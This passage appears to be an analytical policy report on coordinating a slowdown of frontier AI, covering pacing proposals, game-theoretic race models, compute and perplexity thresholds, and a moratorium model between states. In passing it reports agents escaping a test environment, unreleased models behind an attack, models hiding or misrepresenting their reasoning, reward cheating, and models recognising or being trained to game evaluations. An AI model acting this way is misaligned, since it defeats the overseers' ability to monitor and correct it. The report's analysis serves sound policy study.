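The White House accord does not limit the speed of AI development, although leaders of several of the companies that signed it had spoken in favour of slowing down earlier that month. Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, to check whether it kept its commitments. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied favourably the same day.

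Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies on behalf of other subscribers. They argue that the essay and the replies formed an illegal agreement that would make subscriptions less valuable, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

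Other critics distrust the proposal because of who made it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and asks whether the industry should police itself. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites Doctorow and Horowitz, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. Fudenberg and Koh themselves ask whether labs that care only about profit would slow down without the government's help.

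### When two labs would hold back

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises at a fixed speed *g*, and each of the two firms has a top speed of one. If time is measured in years, one unit of capability is a year of work at top speed, and *g* = 0.5 means that safety advances half as fast as the labs could. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a hazard rate of λ per year. The hazard rate can rise with the distance above the threshold, but it is constant in the example below.

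A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profit at the rate e^(α*A* − β*B*). Its profit grows at the rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at the rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose that the two firms are level with each other and with the safety threshold. If they pace, both move at speed *g*, their profits grow by *g*(α − β) a year, and there is no danger. If they race, profits grow by α − β a year, but both firms face the hazard. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to yearly growth and costs λ, so pacing is at least as good for both when

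λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

A leader whose rival will race regardless has a different choice. If the leader slows to *g*, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α, and it gets no benefit from a slower rival. It does at least as well by racing when

λ ≤ (1 − *g*)α.

These two limits divide the possibilities into three regions.

| Hazard | What the firms can do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Race; permanent pacing is impossible |
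| Between the limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pace; constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

Suppose α − β is 0.10 and λ is 0.06. If the speed of safety research, *g*, is 0.5, λ is above its lower limit of 0.05 and pacing is better for both labs. If *g* is 0.25, the limit is 0.075 and racing is better. The break-even value of *g* is 0.4, so a fall of just over a fifth from 0.5 reverses the advice. If α is 0.20 and β is 0.10, racing stops being an equilibrium once *g* exceeds 0.7, and between 0.4 and 0.7 either outcome is possible (own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's conditions).

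Reducing the hazard makes pacing harder to sustain. With *g* at 0.5, audits that cut λ from 0.06 to below 0.05, without speeding up safety research, would leave the labs unable to sustain permanent pacing. They would then face a smaller hazard every year instead of avoiding it entirely by pacing.

If the labs are already above the threshold, pacing begins with a pause while safety catches up, and their existing models remain dangerous in the meantime. In the example, two equally advanced labs that discount future profits at 25 per cent a year prefer to keep racing if the pause would last more than about five and a half months. With *g* at 0.5, each month of racing adds a month to the pause, so labs that started at the threshold and raced while they negotiated would no longer want to pace after about five and a half months (own calculations).

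The model only partly supports the objection about incumbents. In its pacing equilibrium, the trailing firm races until it catches up, and the leader eventually waits for it, so the leader loses its advantage. Amodei describes a gentler arrangement, writing that coordinated pacing would not require frontier developers to sacrifice commercial advantage. But the model has no third firm. Outside evaluators and compulsory tests would cost a small newcomer more, relative to its size, than they cost Anthropic or Google. If a newcomer entered and refused to slow down, the established labs in the example would probably race too, because the hazard of 0.06 is below the upper limit of 0.10.

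### Changing what labs expect

Between the two limits, a policy can move labs from racing to pacing by changing only what each lab expects the other to do, while the primitives α, β, *g* and λ keep their values. This reply to the Lucas critique differs from showing that a primitive is stable. Lucas objected to analysts who held expectations fixed while policy changed them, but here the policy is meant to change expectations, and the model already describes both outcomes.

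The reply has limits, because an adviser still needs to know that the hazard is above the lower limit and will stay there once the policy is in force. The model also doesn't show how to change a lab's expectations, and slowing down may not be enough by itself to change them. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, a leader paces until its rival catches up, sees that the rival is still racing, and starts racing again. The leader ends up with about 1.5 per cent less than if it had never slowed.

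A loss that small might be worth risking. Suppose that, in the example above, one lab is level with the safety threshold and three weeks of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If it paces, the rival catches up after six weeks. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has lost about 0.5 per cent of its expected profits. If the rival paces too, the leader gains 4.4 per cent. Slowing down is worthwhile if the leader thinks its rival is at least 9 per cent likely to do the same (own calculation). This assumes the leader can see at once whether its rival has slowed down.

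Anthropic has since taken two steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the waiting period could grow over time.

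Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives much lower estimates of the effect on progress. These are medians from a model by the AI Futures Project, and their uncertainty is wide.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities, probably a slight underestimate |
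| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research; about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90 day waiting period, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

The first figure is so small partly because a lab can continue its other research while it postpones a training run. A rival learns little from the postponement, because a lab that meant to keep racing could do the same. The waiting period is a better signal if someone can check that Anthropic keeps to it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog.

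There is some evidence that labs copy one another's restraint, though it comes from Anthropic. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But adopting a popular practice may be much easier for a company than slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by competing to lead, Anthropic also induces others to race towards superintelligence.

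OpenAI has slowed down at times, but not clearly in response to Anthropic. Fortune reported in a September headline that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents had escaped a test environment. Mills reports that OpenAI has adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. OpenAI could have taken either step because of its own view of the danger.

The antitrust suit could make it harder for labs to change one another's expectations. In the model, two labs can pace without an agreement, and the plaintiffs accept a company slowing down on its own. But each lab has to believe that the other will slow down too, and public statements are an obvious way to create that belief. The plaintiffs cite such statements as evidence of an illegal agreement. If a court agrees, lawyers may advise labs to say less about their plans, even though α, β, *g* and λ would be unchanged.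 Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between labs, or at least to enable them.

### Would safety research keep up?

The model holds the speed of safety research, *g*, fixed, but a slowdown could raise or lower it. Labs could raise *g* by moving staff and compute from capability work to safety. A slowdown could also lower *g* by delaying stronger models, which safety researchers need both to study and to help with their work.

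Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned little about aligning capable agents from the models of that time. He compares studying those models for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He describes current models as an "almost endless gold mine" of insight and believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

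In the example, the advice would reverse if more than a third of the speed of safety research came from having newer models to work with (own calculation). Suppose that safety research advances at 0.5 when labs race. If labs slow down, the part of that speed that depends on newer models shrinks in proportion to the labs' speed. Safety research then slows, so the labs have to slow further to stay at the threshold, until the two speeds settle at the same level. If the dependent part is a third, they settle at 0.4, the break-even point below which racing is better for the labs. By the same reasoning, pacing becomes more attractive if labs put the resources they free into safety.

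The evidence doesn't settle which effect is larger. If safety researchers can learn as much from current models as Amodei believes, they could probably go without stronger ones for a while. However, researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it. Some such problems may appear only in stronger models, in which case work on older ones would not be enough. Researchers would be less likely to run short of useful models in a short slowdown than in a long one, but Lifland argues that many years are needed to make the risk very small.

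Faster capability research could also reverse the advice. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic's pace of improving its models on well-specified tasks had probably about doubled.

In the example, doubling the labs' top speed while safety research stayed the same would halve *g* to 0.25. It would also double the yearly growth in profits from racing, so the lower limit on the hazard would rise from 0.05 to 0.15. If the speed of safety research also doubled, the limit would still rise to 0.10, and the labs would race unless the yearly hazard had increased to match. With safety research unchanged, a rise of more than 10 per cent in top speed would reverse the advice (own calculations).

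### Models that rivals cannot see

So far, each lab has known its rival's capabilities at every moment. In another version of the model, a new capability stays inside the lab for a fixed time, the deployment lag, before it becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A lab that secretly exceeds the agreed pace can then race for the whole lag before its rival notices. By then it has a lead of (1 − *g*) times the lag, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing too.

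Labs cannot sustain pacing at any lag if the hazard is below the lower limit, and they can sustain it at every lag if the hazard is above the upper limit. Between the limits, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. The table gives the longest lag at which it is an equilibrium, with λ at 0.06 and a discount rate of 25 per cent (own calculations from Fudenberg and Koh's formula).

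| Speed of safety research, *g* | α = 0.2, β = 0.1 | α = 0.5, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13 months | 3 months |
| 0.45 | 5.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.42 | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| 0.40 | None | None |

The gain from advancing together, α − β, is the same in both columns, but in the second a lab gains more from being ahead of its rival, so a secret lead is more tempting. A lag of a few months could be harmless or could make pacing fail, depending on how fiercely the labs compete and how fast safety research moves.

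The lag seems to have grown during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR found none of them significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of 19 May, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. In November, sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The comparison is rough because METR tested the models directly, whereas Mills relied on unnamed people, and because a lab can document a model publicly without releasing it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

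Safety rules can lengthen the lag. OpenAI's new requirements may slow its releases, and people at both companies have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Outside testing also takes time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days before its release. In the table, with *g* at 0.45 and the stronger rivalry, labs with a one-month lag can sustain pacing. A rule that added two weeks would push their lag past the 1.3-month limit, even if it made each released model safer. A lab could avoid some of that delay by running several checks at once.

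If a government blocks only commercial releases, a lab can keep using a hidden model to build the next one. Amodei proposes that the government should also be able to block internal training and use. His waiting period restricts how a lab uses a new model internally, so it reduces the advantage of keeping the model secret. If a lab releases the model before the period ends, its rivals see it before the lab can use it to build the next one.

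The lag model also assumes that a capability poses no danger until it is deployed. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. If internal models are dangerous from the start, a lab that exceeds the agreed pace faces the danger sooner, which makes cheating somewhat less attractive than in the table. But its rivals would also face the danger sooner, without knowing it.

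Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) likewise favours periodic assessments of a whole company over checks on one model at release, at least for the risk of misalignment. But when METR later assessed Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Under an agreement to slow down, those same developers would need to know whether Anthropic was keeping to the agreed pace.

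A rival may need only a trustworthy verdict on whether a lab has exceeded the agreed pace, not the evidence behind it. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. But evaluators and labs can disagree even about a verdict. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Labs would need a metric that leaves less room for argument, and OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They would also need a rule against withdrawing without public notice, which any company could have done in METR's pilot early in the year, according to URIBurner.

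### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take rivals' behaviour into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed and to acknowledge any adjustment publicly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small.

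A threat similar to these clauses can sustain pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, even though the clauses look like loopholes. Both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. When the hazard is below the upper limit, this threat makes permanent pacing possible if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing at every level of capability they will pass through. If either firm would prefer racing at even one later stage, a permanent agreement is impossible. Labs might expect such a stage when AI can automate most research, because the rewards of a lead could then grow sharply.

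The clauses differ from the model's threat in three ways. They allow a company to loosen its safeguards, whereas the model's firms change their speed. The company decides whether to act, so a rival cannot be sure what will happen if it goes faster than agreed. A developer that never joined the agreement, in China for instance, could also trigger the clauses. The model's firms never retaliate by mistake, because their information is late but accurate. Real labs also act on rumours, as OpenAI did with the Navier–Stokes problem, and a false rumour could end an agreement that no lab had broken.

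## Limits set by a measurement

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, as in most other race models, a lab's capability is a single number. A law or agreement has to limit something an inspector can measure, such as training compute, how accurately a model predicts text, or a test score. These measures have tended to rise with capability in the past. But once a rule limits one of them, developers gain by improving their models in ways the measure misses.

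### Goodhart's law

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when officials use them for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. For example, from 1973 to 1980 a British scheme nicknamed the "corset" penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks responded by guaranteeing bills that companies sold to other investors, which let the companies borrow without adding to deposits. The official figures therefore understated the growth of credit, and they jumped when the government abolished the corset.

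Goodhart's law is about the link between a measure and the thing it stands for. The Lucas critique would apply even if the measure were perfect, because it is about how people respond to a policy. If an inspector could measure a lab's true capability exactly, no lab could game a limit on it. But the limit might still lead labs to move abroad, which a model with a fixed set of players would leave out.

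With an imperfect measure, the two problems overlap. Suppose again that capability depends on effective compute (compute times efficiency). A regulator works out how much compute is dangerous at today's efficiency and sets the limit there. If efficiency doubles, the same limit allows twice as much effective compute. The race model treats efficiency as a primitive, but the limit gives labs a reason to raise it. Efficiency may also rise for unrelated reasons. In either case the limit no longer matches the dangerous level of capability, but this is Goodhart's law only when the limit caused the rise.

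### Training compute in law

Three laws use training compute, counted in arithmetic operations, to decide which models need special attention.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Duties began in August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 |
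| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents; large developers also publish a risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Large developers publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

None of the three puts a cap on training. A developer can train as large a model as it likes if it accepts the duties that come with crossing the threshold. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it called 10²⁶ an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it.

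On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms and added that the 10²⁶ threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A reply there points out that because McCandlish said only "most", the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶.

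The Epoch AI estimates given earlier for 2025 show the same problem. A 10²⁶ threshold covers Grok 3 but not GPT-5, which scored 11 points higher. Four open-weight models that roughly matched or beat Grok 3 were below even the European threshold.

If methods improve threefold a year, as in the earlier calculation on export controls, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. At that rate, this would offset about two years of progress (own calculations).

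Distillation lowers the count further. Under the EU Act's recitals, compute used to generate synthetic training data should count, but a developer that buys answers from someone else's model may not know how much compute produced them. By contrast, the bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 extended coverage to models distilled from a frontier model if their own compute cost more than $5 million.

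Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the thresholds, but it may add far more capability than the same amount used in pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, and no training threshold includes that.

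Running a model at a given level of performance has also become much cheaper, because both chips and methods have improved. Developers can therefore use more compute for each answer without spending more.

### Did the thresholds cause any of this?

Regulatory thresholds probably caused very little of the improvement in training efficiency. Training costs were already falling steeply between 2020 and 2022, before any of these thresholds existed. Epoch AI dates a 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, a few months after an American executive order and the draft EU Act had introduced thresholds. But the acceleration also roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which labs had strong commercial reasons to build. In China, labs had a further reason to economise because chips were scarce.

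If developers were avoiding a threshold, many models would probably fall just below it. Economists look for this kind of bunching in tax returns, where people keep their income just below the level at which a higher rate begins. Anthropic's disclosure suggests no such bunching, since many of its models used considerably less than 10²⁶. A company trying to escape regulation would also be unlikely to propose a threshold ten times lower, particularly as McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

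The duties are also light compared with the delay from avoiding them. Suppose a lab plans a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and could cut it by 17 per cent to stay below the threshold. If compute grows 4.1-fold and methods improve threefold each year, the cut sets the lab back by just under four weeks (own calculation), a delay few labs would accept to avoid publishing a report.

Labs might keep their models just below the threshold if the duties were heavier. If a lab had to wait 60 days before using any model above the threshold, it would lose less by cutting its compute by up to a third than by waiting. With a 90-day wait, it would accept a cut of up to 46 per cent (own calculations). The absence of bunching under today's laws is therefore weak evidence about how labs would behave if the same threshold triggered a pause. This is Lucas's original point, since the labs' past behaviour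 was a response to rules that weren't worth the trouble of avoiding.

### OpenAI's proposal

A limit on predictive accuracy would not become outdated just because labs learned to train with less compute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for using perplexity to compare developers and published OpenAI's own scores. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

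Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen, and lower is better. Suppose a model gives the three words that actually come next probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it had given equal probability to four words each time. A better model gives the same words probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so its perplexity is the cube root of 10, or about 2.15. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.77 for the second.

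GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to below about 2.2. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, which is a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to the uncertainty between two equally likely options (own conversions).

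That point may not be far off. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.70 in less than eight months, compared with four and a half years at the older rate (own calculation). The newer rate is based on only a few months of data and may not hold, but if it does, an agreement that took two years to negotiate could easily arrive too late.

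Perplexity has an advantage over tests of particular dangers. Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from progress in pretraining, that nobody knows in advance what they will be, and that labs may not be testing for them. A biological-weapons test can't detect an unexpected ability in another area. A lab can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit could stop development before the model acquired most of its practical skills.

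Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's proposed limits would be based on "perplexity and other measurements". Each limit would hold until labs reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

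### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer responded four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. The figures below come from a Chinese commentary on the essay, *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026).

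| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, had almost the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

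These numbers allow a rough estimate of the break-even response. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.027 lower than GPT-4o's, and it scored 10 points higher. If a limit had ruled out that improvement, labs could have cancelled the limit's effect by getting 10 extra points from reinforcement learning, less than half of the 22 points that separate GPT-4o from o3 (own calculation). The comparison is crude because the models differ in more than loss. OpenAI also gained those 22 points without any limit, and only gains that labs would not otherwise have made count as a response. Still, 10 points does not look out of reach for labs that have just had to move staff and compute out of pretraining.

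Kaplan's comparison comes mostly from a period when labs were already relying on reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being released almost three years apart, but that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. An unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 has a much lower loss and is clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). How well loss tracks capability thus depends on where labs direct their effort, and a limit on loss would change where they direct it. A limit calibrated on data from 2026 could therefore work as badly as it would have in 2024.

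The second objection is that labs could easily game the measure. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that a lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse without making the model weaker. The better model in the example above has a log-perplexity of 0.77. If its developer cuts every probability by a tenth and assigns the freed probability to nonsense strings that never occur, the model still ranks real words in the same order, but its log-perplexity rises to 0.87. At the recent rate of progress, this increase conceals about eight months of improvement (own calculation).

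An evaluator with full access could detect that trick by rescaling the probabilities, but subtler ones would be harder to find. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a lab facing a similar test could leave most code out of pretraining and teach programming by reinforcement learning instead. A loss limit would give labs a reason to keep anything resembling the test out of training, whereas the usual worry about benchmarks is that test material leaks in and raises scores.

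Researchers disagree about how serious this is. Zach Stein-Perlman, who works on AI policy, expects that labs could easily worsen their perplexity without losing important capabilities. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) argues that pretraining perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives, unless a lab deliberately sabotages its result on a known dataset. Davidmanheim sees a problem even if labs are honest, because models divide text into pieces called tokens and Anthropic's models use many more per word. If a model gives a one-token word a probability of 0.25, its log-perplexity is 1.39. Another model that splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5 has predicted the word equally well, but its log-perplexity is 0.69 (own calculation). Labs could remove the discrepancy by averaging over characters instead of tokens,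 and OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not difficult.

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss alone would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. During reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns the reward, including cheating if the task allows it. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In a race model, the limit would therefore raise the hazard at a given capability. If hazard is proportional to capability above the safety threshold and a limit reduces that excess by a fifth, a 25 per cent rise in hazard per unit of excess would cancel the benefit (own calculation).

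Labs would also keep learning while they waited. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that they might spend the time finding better ways to train. If a limit held for a year while methods improved threefold and compute grew 4.1-fold, labs would have about twelve times as much effective compute when it ended (own calculation). They could then make up much of the year's delay in a single training run, just as measured money caught up after the "corset" limit on bank deposits was lifted. The delay would still be useful if safety research had advanced enough in the meantime, but labs would have less time to study each new capability before reaching the next.

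### Harder measures to escape

Kaplan would keep loss as a measure and add three others: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Using several measures helps because they miss different things (this report's own comparison).

| Source of added capability | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Tests of the finished model |
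|---|---|---|---|
| More efficient pretraining | Misses it | Registers it | Register it |
| Reinforcement learning | Counts the compute, not the skill gained | Misses it | Register it |
| More compute at run time | Misses it | Misses it | Register it if testers can spend as much as users |

Each measure needs its own threshold, and exceeding any one threshold should trigger the limit. If regulators averaged the measures into one index, a lab could offset a large gain in one by depressing another that was easy to distort. Separate thresholds would cause more false alarms, however, since a harmless model might exceed just one.

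Tests can also measure the danger directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes trials that compare how well novices perform steps from a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. A lab can't pass such a test by cutting its compute or distorting its loss, but it can train the model to refuse during the test or give the evaluators a weaker version.

Unannounced tests are harder to game. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during the test, and researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars on ordinary roads. An AI evaluator might similarly sample a lab's everyday internal use. But a model may recognise a test even if its developer has done nothing to help it, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. Evaluators would then have to make the test resemble normal work as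 well as surprise the company.

Regulators can revise thresholds as methods improve. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure without a new act of parliament and can designate capable models below it. California's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. With efficiency tripling each year, a two-year-old threshold allows nine times the effective compute intended. Revision can also discourage disclosure. Soviet factories held back output because a good year brought a higher quota, and labs will likewise reveal less if regulators lower the compute threshold whenever a lab reveals a more efficient method. McCandlish's disclosure already carried a competitive disadvantage, and a stricter rule would add to it.

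Rules can also apply to firms instead of individual models. California partly does this by requiring a risk framework only from developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates. Revenue is hard to understate, because a lab must either forgo income or hide it from its accountants and investors. A firm-level rule can also cover unreleased models and research methods, which matter for a race before any product appears. A revenue threshold misses small firms, however, including those that distil a capable model cheaply. California's rule also depends on training compute, so even a very large company could avoid it by keeping every model below 10²⁶ operations.

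## A moratorium or deterrence between two states

No court can fine two rival governments or inspect their laboratories, so an agreement between them lasts only while each prefers to keep it. Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence (AI that greatly outperforms people in almost every economically valuable field) argue that each state would prefer to break it, because a state that stops gives its rival the lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* disputes this with a model in which a moratorium can serve both states' interests if they fear losing control of the technology enough.

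### When a pause serves both states

A leader and a laggard each decide once whether to race or to pause. One of them always builds superintelligence first. If the winner paused, its system is safe. If it raced, it loses control with a probability of 15 per cent, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner, and everything else depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap Δ, which is the leader's head start
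- the winner's advantage *W*, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *W* for the loser of a safe race
- the cost *C* of uncontrolled superintelligence, which both states suffer and which can exceed 1
- technological uncertainty σ.

When both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

This is the rule Emery-Xu and colleagues used for luck in a race, with 1/σ as the decisiveness. The paper describes σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But the formulas always produce a winner, so σ only affects how easily luck can outweigh a head start.

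A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in capability by skipping precautions. If Δ and σ are both 0.1, *W* is 1 and *C* is 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first (own calculations from the paper's formulas).

| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.10, 0.25 |
| Leader races | 0.37, −0.34 | 0.17, −0.22 |

If the leader pauses, the laggard could raise its chance of winning from 27 to 62 per cent by racing, but it still does slightly better by pausing because winning by racing might end in disaster. The leader has even less reason to break the pause, so a mutual pause is an equilibrium. A mutual race is also an equilibrium, because each state does better by racing if it expects the other to race.

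In general, the laggard keeps to a mutual pause when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−*r*/σ))*P*/*r* − 1,

where *r* is the 15 per cent risk. The leader would rather pause alone than join a race when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *r*)(e^(*r*/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*)/*r* − 1.

The table gives both thresholds for several cases (own calculations).

| Gap Δ | Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | *C* at which a mutual pause becomes an equilibrium | *C* at which a mutual race stops being one |
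|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.87 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.79 | 4.31 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 3.56 | 1.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 2.71 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.39 |

With a gap of 0.2 and a cost between 1.35 and 3.56, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome the paper calls "Subversion". The paper also describes racing as dominant when the states are nearly level, but its own formulas only partly support this. At exact parity, a mutual pause becomes possible at a lower cost than at any other gap, but a mutual race also remains possible until the cost is very high. Two equal states can therefore agree to pause fairly easily, though they can just as easily lose confidence in each other and race.

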